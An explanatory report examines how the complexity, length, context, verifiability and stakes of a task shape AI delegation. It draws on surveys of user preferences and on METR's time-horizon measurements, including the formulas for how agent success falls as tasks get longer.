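# Where AI assistance helps and harms across task complexity and time horizon

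## The ways in which tasks differ

Since ChatGPT was released in late 2022, office workers, programmers, clinicians and students have given a growing share of their work to artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them use large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Some people ask for a single paragraph or a spreadsheet formula, while others hand over an entire piece of work and come back for the result. Users tend to give AI short, routine jobs and to prefer a human for complex projects, following a common rule of thumb that AI is good at simple tasks and bad at complex ones. The words "simple" and "complex" cover several properties that vary separately, so whether the rule is right depends on which properties are meant.

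An account manager at an office furniture firm has two tasks. The first is to answer a customer's email asking why two chairs have not arrived and whether the driver can leave them with a neighbour. A good reply takes five minutes. The second is to manage a project to furnish a dental practice's new premises, which takes about sixty hours of work over six weeks. The dentists want the waiting room to feel "less like a dentist's". The budget shrinks in week three, when the builders overrun. The practice manager, who signs the orders, still remembers a late delivery from two years ago. Nearly everyone would call the email simple and the project complex, but that distinction covers at least five differences.

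### Assistance, delegation and agents

The account manager can use AI on either task in two ways. In assistance, a person does the task and uses AI for parts of it, steering as the work goes on. For example, the account manager writes the reply and asks a chatbot to soften one blunt sentence. In delegation, a person hands the whole task to an AI and sees the result at the end or at set points. For example, the AI reads the customer's message, looks up the order and writes the reply. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegation passes on authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. If a delegated reply promises a refund that the firm does not owe, it is less clear who must answer for the mistake than if the account manager had written the reply.

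Delegating anything longer than a single reply usually takes an agent, an AI model that works in a loop, using tools and choosing its next step until it stops. An agent asked to find the missing chairs might query the order database, see that a courier has them, learn from the courier's tracking page that the van broke down, and draft a reply. If the database had placed the chairs in the warehouse, the agent would have taken different steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop, which lets it try a strategy and adapt to the outcome. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, contrasts agents with workflows, in which a programmer fixes the steps in advance. A workflow would run the same checks in the same order for every late parcel.

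Definitions of "agent" vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a looser definition that includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not rise with its capability. Developers can limit the number of steps an agent takes or build in checkpoints where it pauses for a person. The same model can therefore assist one user and take delegated work from another.

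### Length, complexity and context

Task length is the time a skilled human would need for the task. The reply about the chairs is a five-minute task even if a model writes it in four seconds. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. People often misread the time horizon as the time an AI can work unattended.

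Repeating a short task does not make it a long one. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. By the same reasoning, answering two hundred customer emails is a short task done many times, even if it fills a week. Nobody could split the dental project that way, because the choice of desks in week four depends on the floor plan from week two.

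Task complexity is how many interdependent parts, unclear goals and changing conditions a task has, whatever its length. Much of this definition goes back to Wood's *Task complexity* (1986), which separates component, coordinative and dynamic complexity. A salad with fifteen ingredients has many components, but the cook can chop them in any order. A roast dinner may have fewer components but more coordinative complexity, because everything has to be hot at the same time. If a guest tells the cook partway through that she no longer eats meat, the dinner also becomes dynamically complex, because the conditions have changed during the work.

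Unclear goals add a separate problem. Several furniture plans might make a waiting room feel "less like a dentist's", and the dentists may not know which one works until they see it. Tomašev and colleagues list this separately as subjectivity, and use "complexity" partly to mean how sophisticated a task's reasoning must be. But difficulty is different from complexity in Wood's sense. A chess problem can be hard even though it has one goal and the board doesn't change while the solver thinks.

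Context is the background knowledge a task depends on, such as earlier decisions, client preferences and local rules. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define it as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. For example, someone who maintains a software package can guess the cause of a bug from past bugs, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. When METR compared the two groups on a small fault in its own code, a maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a skilled outsider took 81, with equally good results.

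How long a task takes depends on who does it. METR's timings come mostly from people with little prior context, and it suggests reading its two-hour tasks as ones that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

"Context window" is a similar but narrower term for the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. The practice manager's grudge about the late delivery would fit into any context window, but it is missing because nobody wrote it down.

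### Verifiability and stakes

A verifiable task is one whose result someone can check quickly and clearly. Cutting a key takes skill and a machine, but anyone can test the key by turning it in the lock. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) counts a task as verifiable when checking the answer takes less effort than solving the problem. It gives the example of a web address from a chatbot, which may not exist but can be checked by clicking it. Code is also verifiable, since a programmer can run it.

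Verifiability also affects how good AI gets at a task. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), calls it the most predictive feature because a model can practise a verifiable task. To practise, the model must be able to restart the task, attempt it many times efficiently, and get an automatic score. A task can be easy for a user to check without meeting these conditions. For example, a cook can judge a sauce by tasting it, but no automatic process can score the many sauces a model would need to practise on.

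Hard-to-verify tasks are a varied group. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. Some checks are possible but expensive, such as finding out whether a bridge design will stand for a century, while other qualities, such as whether a waiting room feels right, can't be tested at any price. Many tasks are mixed. The account manager can check the delivery date in a draft reply against the order record in seconds, but judging the tone is harder to reduce to a check. Anthropic's guide makes the same point about code, where automated tests help to verify that a program functions but human review remains crucial for deciding whether it suits the wider system.

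A task is high-stakes if an undetected error would do serious or irreversible harm. Giving a neighbour's diabetic cat its insulin takes less time than watering their plants, but the stakes are higher. Tomašev and colleagues divide stakes into criticality (how severe the consequences are) and reversibility (whether anyone can undo them). In their scheme, drafting an email is reversible but sending it is not. An irreversible step can still do little harm, such as sending an email with the wrong delivery day, which a second email can correct.

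The word "undetected" also matters in that definition, because if somebody catches an error in time, the only consequence is having to redo the work. Stakes and verifiability therefore have to be considered together.

### How the properties go together and come apart

People have good reasons to treat these differences as a single scale from simple to complex. A long task leaves more time for conditions to change and for unwritten context to build up. Kwa and colleagues scored some of METR's test tasks for "messiness", which includes changing surroundings, irreversible mistakes and having no provided way to check an answer. The messier tasks tended to be longer. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) adds that long tasks combine several steps, and if even one step needs a human, such as a sign-off, the whole task can't be fully delegated.

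Someone who handled only customer emails and client projects would never notice that the scale is really several. Two other tasks make it visible.

| Task | Length | Complexity | Context | Checking the result | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | 5 minutes | Low | Little, mostly in the order record | Facts in seconds, tone by reading | Low |
| Drug dose | 2 minutes | Low | The patient's weight, allergies and other medicines | Easy for the arithmetic, harder for the choice of drug | High |
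| Large code translation with tests | Months to a year or more | Many linked parts, but one fixed goal | Mostly in the old code | Largely automatic | Depends on who relies on the program |
| Client project | 60 hours over six weeks | High | Much, largely unwritten | Slow and partial | Moderate: money and the client's goodwill |

The drug dose calculation is shorter than the email and just as routine. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, a 12-kilogram child needs 180 milligrams, but a misplaced decimal point makes it 1,800. That risk can't be judged from the length or complexity of the calculation.

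The code translation departs from the scale in the other direction, because it would have taken people far longer than the dental project and yet went quickly with AI. Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, and in 2026 its co-founder Jarred Sumner used Claude to rewrite it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's estimate that the 535,496 lines of Zig would have taken a small team of engineers a year. According to Anthropic, the translation took less than two weeks and passed every existing test before it replaced the old code. Nineteen faults surfaced afterwards, and the team has fixed them. Anthropic has an interest in the story because it bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, as he discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). The work went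 quickly because the goal stayed fixed (the new program had to do what the old one did) and the team could check the result with a test suite containing a million assertions.

Even this was not pure delegation, as Sumner describes monitoring the agents for most of 11 days, reading their output by hand and having Claude adjust the process when something went wrong (quoted in Willison, 2026). The same kind of work can be done in a way that is closer to assistance. Kling (2026) used AI coding agents to translate about 25,000 lines into Rust for the web browser Ladybird, but decided what to port and in what order, and directed the agents through hundreds of small prompts. This took about two weeks instead of several months by hand. The new code had to produce output byte-for-byte identical to that of the old code, and Ladybird (2026) reports no regressions across more than 65,000 tests.

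A task's length also doesn't always predict how hard it is for AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) finds that a video's length is a poor guide to whether a model can answer questions about it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial reasoning as an example of something that is quick for humans but hard for AI.

### Several claims and three outcomes

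"AI is good at simple tasks and bad at complex ones" might mean that AI fails more often as tasks get longer, that it handles interdependent parts or shifting goals badly, that it lacks context, or that it does worst where nobody can check the answer. Any of these could be true without the others, and they call for different remedies. An account manager can write down missing context, but if the goal keeps changing, they need to talk to the client more often.

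The rule might also be about stakes rather than ability. Suppose an AI gets 19 out of 20 right, on emails and on drug doses alike. If an email takes five minutes to write, writing twenty takes 100 minutes. Reading twenty AI drafts at a minute each and rewriting the bad one takes 25, provided the reader spots the bad one. Checking a dose properly means redoing the calculation, so the AI saves no time, and without the check one patient in twenty gets the wrong amount. More generally, METR (2026) writes in a note on the limits of its own measure that some tasks that need high reliability and are hard to verify are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

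Finally, "good at" can refer to three different outcomes. The first is what the AI achieves alone, which most tests of agents measure. The second is what a person achieves with the AI, compared with what they achieve without it. An AI that could not run the dental project might still save the account manager hours by drafting the weekly updates. But if the account manager rewrites every email out of habit, even excellent drafts save no time. METR warns against inferring the second outcome from the first, which would require knowing how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work by hand.

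User preference, the remaining outcome, need not follow either of the others. Anthropic's study of agent use concludes that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle. Some of that reluctance may come from underrating the AI, and some from judging fairly how much work it takes to check it. The dentists may also want to deal with a person, and no measurement of performance would show that they are mistaken.

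## What users prefer to hand to AI

In the first half of 2025, Challapally, Pease and colleagues surveyed business users for *The GenAI Divide* (2025), asking whether they would assign a task to AI or to a junior colleague. 70% chose the AI for quick tasks such as emails, summaries and basic analysis, and 90% chose the colleague for complex projects. Challapally and colleagues conclude that people keep complex work for humans because AI doesn't remember or learn. The preference is probably real, but the survey is weak evidence for that explanation.

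### The MIT NANDA report

The four authors worked with Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and builds infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. The only reviewer they name is one of the four authors.

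The main example is a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised tool for analysing contracts. She kept using ChatGPT for drafting because she could steer the conversation until she had what she needed. But she would not rely on it for sensitive contracts, because it didn't retain her clients' preferences or learn from her edits. It repeated its mistakes, and she had to supply the background again in every session. For high-stakes work, she told the interviewers, "I need a system that accumulates knowledge and improves over time."

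Challapally and colleagues generalise from complaints like hers. They write that the dividing line is memory, adaptability and the capability to learn, rather than intelligence. A junior colleague who hears once that a client hates long emails will remember it next month, whereas the lawyer has to tell the chatbot again. They propose agents that have lasting memory and learn from feedback.

The question combined length with client contact by describing complex projects as "multi-week work, client management", while the title of the chart of answers refers to high-stakes work. Someone who would let an AI spend three weeks translating old code, but would never let it phone a client, had to give one answer for both. Challapally and colleagues describe the same 90% as a preference about "complex or long-term" work in one place and "mission-critical work" in another. *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is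 booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) repeated the mission-critical description in Fortune. These descriptions are not interchangeable, because a task such as setting a drug dose is mission-critical but takes only two minutes.

Challapally and colleagues do not report how many people answered. Even if only 52 did, one for each organisation, chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 70% choosing AI to 10%. The selection of respondents is a bigger concern, because their organisations had all agreed to discuss their AI projects. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that such organisations may be unusually experimental or cautious.

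The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the preference. The explanation rests on users' complaints, and people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster. The chart of barriers to using AI in core work has four bars, all about learning or context: the AI doesn't learn from feedback, it needs too much context each time, users can't customise it, and it breaks in unusual cases without adapting. The chart can't show whether people worried more about other things, such as confidentiality or who would answer for a mistake. When the researchers asked separately why AI projects stall, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and concern about output quality second. The concern about quality is hard to reconcile with the claim that intelligence isn't the problem, although Challapally and colleagues attribute it to missing context.

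One table in the paper lists a test version of ChatGPT with memory among the tools that remember and learn well. If memory determines whether people give AI long projects, users of that version should have been more willing to do so, but Challapally and colleagues do not report whether they were.

The authors also had an interest in the answer. They name NANDA among the frameworks that will help companies get past the problem they describe. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, points out that all four authors work on AI agents and that they included no conflict-of-interest statement, although their acknowledgements explain what NANDA builds. Wiblin adds that they may well be right that such tools help businesses.

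The report's best-known claim, that 95% of company AI projects fail, is a further reason for caution. Of the organisations in the report, 60% had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into use. Wiblin points out that about a quarter of the pilots therefore succeeded, and that most of the "failures" were organisations that never ran one. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, who could find no support for the 95% figure and called on the project to release its data or retract the report.

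### Which tasks workers want automated

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey from the same months, separates some of what the NANDA question combined. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rated tasks from their own jobs. A credit analyst, for example, might rate analysing financial statements to judge the risk of a loan. The researchers recruited workers through the survey platform Prolific, the freelancing site Upwork and LinkedIn, so this was not a random sample either, but its mix of economic sectors was close to that of the US workforce.

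For the main question, workers rated how much of a task they would want to hand to AI if it could do the whole task, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). They first considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. Shao and colleagues had chosen multi-step tasks, so this figure would have been much lower if workers generally refused to hand over complex work. Strong feelings were rare in both directions, with about 7% of tasks averaging 4 or more and about 6% averaging 2 or less.

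This doesn't directly contradict the 90% figure, because Shao and colleagues did not measure how long the tasks took, and a worker who wants AI to do a task "moderately" might still pick a colleague if forced to choose. But it suggests that for most multi-step work, preferences fall somewhere between AI and a colleague, which a two-option question can't show.

The survey also suggests why workers want some tasks automated and not others. Among workers who were at least moderately in favour of automating a task, 69% wanted to free up time for more valuable work and 47% said the task was repetitive, so the rule of thumb that people like to hand over routine work is right. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed, or tasks they feared could put them out of work if automated, though both correlations were weak (-0.28 and -0.22). In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored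 above the midpoint for desire for automation. Several people in that sector welcomed help with organising their work but did not want AI to create the content.

Contact with other people mattered too. Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration between worker and AI each task would need, on a five-level scale from none to essential. Interpersonal communication most clearly distinguished the tasks that workers rated highest. *The GenAI Divide* included client management in its definition of a complex project, which may explain much of its 90%. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), a survey of 202 workers, found a similar pattern. Workers associated the tasks that AI is unlikely to affect with relationships and meeting people in person, and the tasks it is likely to affect with creativity and autonomy, which are not typical of routine work.

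Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most often chose the middle level of the collaboration scale, which Shao and colleagues call "equal partnership" and treat as what workers desire. But the question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so the answers also reflect what workers believed AI could do. A panel of 52 AI experts rated the same tasks. Workers asked for more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, and for less on about a quarter.

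### Memory, accountability and doubt

People might also prefer a colleague because they want someone to hold accountable. If a junior lawyer sends a client the wrong contract, the firm can ask what happened, and the junior has a reputation to protect. Even an AI with a perfect memory would have nothing to lose. If this is the real objection, people should be happy for AI to do much of the work, provided a person approves the important steps.

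Some users want to keep approval over what an AI does for them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026, all of whom had used AI before. Each person considered nine everyday and work scenarios from a pool of 45. On average, they trusted a human and an AI together about as much as a human worker (3.43 and 3.41 on a five-point scale), and trusted an AI agent alone less (3.02). One respondent wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another would let it find an appointment but not confirm one without asking.

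Wheeler and colleagues call this pattern "bounded autonomy" and treat it as a central finding. But when they sorted 2,156 written answers about how the AI should do the task, they found that respondents explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for a person in only 8.8% of them. The question didn't mention oversight, so other respondents may have taken it for granted, but these answers are weak evidence that users generally demand it.

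People may also want to approve what an AI does for reasons other than having someone to blame. The person booking the appointment may know about a school play that isn't in the calendar, which would fit Challapally and colleagues' point about missing context, or they may expect the AI to get the time wrong. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) summarises earlier workshops in which 54 knowledge workers often expected AI to do menial work under human review, but these don't settle why people want the review either. The NANDA question offered a junior colleague, whose boss usually has to answer to the client anyway. Accountability can therefore explain only part of the choice of the junior, who can, for instance, account for their decisions and take a share of the blame.

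A survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School comes closer to a test. They asked 2,357 US adults to rate a sample of occupations twice, first considering AI as it was, then an imaginary AI that did the job better than humans and at a lower cost. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes the survey. Friis and Riley used quotas to match respondents to the US census, according to the abstract in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, a larger change than would be likely if people mainly wanted someone to hold responsible.

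In the survey, people still objected to using AI in a small set of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however good it was, because they thought using it there was wrong in itself. That objection has little to do with memory or accountability. Accountability could still explain some of the objections that a better AI did overcome, since a better AI would make fewer mistakes for anyone to answer for. The survey is a limited guide to delegation because members of the public were judging whole occupations and a hypothetical AI.

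Still, doubt about whether AI will do the job well seems to explain more of the reluctance than accountability does. When Shao and colleagues asked workers how they imagined using AI, 28% voiced fears or other negative feelings. Of those, 45% did not trust its accuracy, capability or reliability, 23% feared for their jobs, and 16% disliked its lack of human qualities. Wheeler and colleagues found that trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much of a task people wanted to hand over. People wanted almost half a point more automation for each extra point of trust. After accounting for trust and other factors, the researchers found no clear difference based on how much a task affected other people's well-being. But trusting an AI with a task is nearly the same attitude as wanting it to do the task, so this correlation is of little use in explaining where the trust comes from.

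AI's poor memory may be one reason for the doubt, as it was for the lawyer. But respondents in these surveys were never asked to choose between an AI that forgets and an otherwise identical one that remembers. Whether memory limits hold models back on long tasks is also a technical question that opinion surveys can't settle.

### Whether preferences have moved

Models improved a great deal between early 2025 and mid-2026, but what people say they want from AI at work seems to have changed little. Wheeler and colleagues asked almost the same main question as Shao and colleagues had a year earlier. The average answer for their workplace scenarios was 1.96 on a scale from 0 to 4, just under the midpoint, where the typical task in the earlier survey also fell. People wanted AI to do the entire task in only 11.1% of the 2026 workplace answers, compared with 25.3% for communication and 21.1% for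 travel.

This comparison is rough because Shao and colleagues asked people about their own jobs, while Wheeler and colleagues used five workplace scenarios that some respondents had never faced. In their sample, 62% viewed AI positively, which makes the lack of a rise more striking.

Actual use of AI has moved further toward delegation, at least among Claude users. Anthropic sorts conversations into augmentation, which roughly corresponds to assistance, and automation, which is closer to delegation. The augmentation share in the chat product fell from 57% in January 2025 to 52% in the next January's study, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). PPC Land puts it at 53% for February 2026. These chat figures leave out coding work that moved to more automated tools over the same period, a shift described in Anthropic's March report on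 Claude usage (2026).

By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) was describing a shift from conversations towards long-running agentic tasks. When people produced a blog post or article in the chat product or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming, the median session for the same kind of task had a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions use the strongest models more often, but Anthropic still found more delegation there when it compared sessions running on the same model. Product design therefore seems to influence how much people hand over, as does model strength, although people who open an agent tool may already have decided to delegate.

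In Anthropic's February data, people who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely than newer users to go back and forth with it, and much less likely to give it an instruction and leave it to do the job. But Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a particular task wanted it to do slightly more of that task. Seeing AI handle a task may make people more willing to delegate that task without changing how they work in general.

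Even heavy users don't describe full delegation as the goal. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage in May and June 2026. About 30% of them work in computing and mathematics, against 4% of US employees, so the group is far from typical. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year. Over the next decade, the average respondent hoped for collaboration in which AI takes over the drudgery and people keep the meaningful work. Many respondents, especially the more experienced, said AI still lacks judgement and management, and it isn't clear that a longer memory would supply either.

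## How success falls as tasks get longer

Surveys show that people hesitate to give AI long tasks, but they can't measure how often AI would finish them. The most detailed evidence on completion rates comes from METR's time horizons, which mainly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In these fields, AI succeeds less often as tasks get longer, so the rule of thumb has some support. But the decline is gradual, and the task length at which leading models succeed half the time rose from about four minutes in 2023 to about a working week in November 2026.

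### How METR measures a time horizon

Each of METR's tasks has written instructions and an automatic scorer. A typical task is to write one function of a program or to train a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories). METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

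*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians, describes the next steps in METR's method. About four people usually attempt each task. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task length is two hours instead of two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

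METR then runs the model as an agent on each task, normally six times. Each run starts afresh and counts as either a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for probabilities, to the model's successes and failures. The curve relates success to the logarithm of task length, so going from one minute to two counts as the same increase as going from one hour to two. Its formula is:

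p = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^b)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task length, T50 is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls. When t equals T50, p is one half for any b. If b is 1, doubling the task length halves the odds of success, so the odds fall from 1:1 at the horizon to 1:2 at twice the horizon. METR reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

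Nguyen and Fithian conclude that task length predicts success well on METR's software tasks overall, although they cite another team that found it a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant work. Even among METR's tasks, those that take a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore reflects much less improvement than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

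### Compounding errors

A long task can be harder than a short one even if its individual steps are no harder. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability r, and a single mistake ruins the task. The probability of success is then r^n. A model that is 99% reliable on each step finishes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

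This fits METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons and suggested that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps.

By the same arithmetic, a small gain in reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps; at 99.9%, it does so after 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the model could now finish tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

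The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the idea to time instead of steps. His model assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of the task, counted in human minutes. The formula is:

p = 0.5^(t / T50)

Success then declines exponentially with task length, from 50% at the time horizon to 25% at twice the horizon and 12.5% at three times the horizon. The formula has no equivalent of b, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it.

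Both versions assume that the agent can't recover from a mistake, but in practice it sometimes can. An agent looking for a customer's missing chairs might read the wrong line of the order database, then notice that the courier's tracking page shows a different address and go back, losing only a little time. Programming offers many chances to recover, because a failed test often reveals an error soon after the agent makes it.

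### Comparing the formulas with a real model

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how far the two formulas can differ. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the LessWrong forum. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so (137 / 25)^b equals 4 and b is about 0.81. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes instead of 25.

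| Task length | Success by the logistic curve | Success by constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 24% | 6% |

The logistic curve is flatter than a constant-hazard curve, so it predicts that GPT-5 will fail more often on short tasks and succeed more often on long ones. The exact figures are uncertain, partly because the 80% point falls between 2 and 30 minutes, where task length is a poor predictor of difficulty.

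Repeated runs of the same task tend to end the same way, which is a better reason to doubt a single constant hazard. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, six runs would all have ended the same way on only about 3% of the tasks.

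Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of model-task pairs, all runs had the same outcome. They would expect roughly 60% if METR's curve gave the right probability of success for each task and the runs were independent.

Many failures therefore depend on the particular task rather than on random slips that could happen in any run. A ten-minute task may need a technique the model can't apply, while a nine-hour task may consist entirely of things it does well. Mixing tasks with such different error rates produces a flat curve, even if errors compound within each task.

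A 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on average, but the chance of success varies between tasks of that length. If a model fails at a task, it will often fail again on another run. If it has succeeded several times at one kind of task, it will probably succeed at the next one too. Someone who delegates the same kind of work every week can therefore learn more from their own record of results than from the average for tasks of that length.

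### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

So far we have assumed that earlier mistakes don't affect the probability of later ones. Sinha and colleagues tested whether they do. They gave models a plan and all the knowledge needed to follow it, much as a clerk might be given a price list and the exact order in which to add up the items, so that any mistakes would come from carrying out the plan. They argue that models fail at longer versions of simple tasks because they execute the steps incorrectly, not because they can't reason.

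The models also became more likely to make a mistake when the conversation contained their own earlier mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, and a text with errors is more likely to continue with errors. The effect was separate from models' general difficulty with long inputs, and using a larger model did not reduce it.

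Suppose an agent pricing the dental practice's furniture copies the wrong price for a desk into the first quote. Even if errors only compounded, this mistake could ruin the task. With self-conditioning, it also makes further pricing errors more likely. Restarting from a corrected quote may then help, because correcting the agent in the same conversation leaves the mistake in its context.

However, Sinha and colleagues found that thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, reduced self-conditioning and let models carry out much longer tasks in a single turn. Leading models now usually think before they act, so self-conditioning may be weaker in the agents people use today.

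METR's results can't show how much self-conditioning remains. If accumulated mistakes made later ones more likely, success would fall slowly at first and then faster than under a constant hazard. GPT-5's curve is flatter than a constant hazard would produce. But GPT-5 is a thinking model, and differences between tasks could also hide a moderate amount of self-conditioning. To separate self-conditioning from task differences, researchers would need to compare runs of the same task with and without early mistakes.

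### Why there is no 99% time horizon

Success rates of 50% and 80% are too low for high-stakes tasks. A hospital that wanted AI to calculate drug doses would need to know what the model can do at least 99% of the time. For GPT-5, the logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds, and a constant hazard gives about 2 minutes.

The fourfold difference comes almost entirely from the choice of formula. METR's curve depends heavily on tasks that models often fail, and both calculations extend it to tasks that models almost never fail. Between the two, the logistic curve covers the whole range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that its assumption about length and difficulty does not hold.

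Measuring the 99% horizon directly would also be hard. METR explains that it would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. Faulty tasks would also matter more. If one task in a hundred has a broken scorer that rejects correct answers, a perfect model would score 99% and be indistinguishable from a model that really fails one task in a hundred.

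Even if every task works, there are too few to show that a model rarely fails. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs to see it complete about 300 independent tasks without failure. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks across all lengths. Running each task six times does not make up the difference, because repeated runs of the same task usually have the same result.

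The drug dose calculation in the first section takes a person about two minutes. For a task of that length, the logistic curve predicts about 31 errors per thousand and a constant hazard predicts about 10, so a hospital that planned for the lower figure could face three times as many errors as it expected. Neither figure comes from tests on drug doses, so the hospital would have to try the model on hundreds of its own cases to estimate the error rate.

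### The latest measurements

By early 2026, models were becoming too capable for METR's tests to measure well. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new suite, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, from about 2 hours 17 minutes (the figure in the example above) to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed.

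The next major result was for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted in January that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a 50% horizon of about 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she reported that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours and called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

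| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide because METR had few tasks that were too hard for it. To locate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

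On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did less well (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

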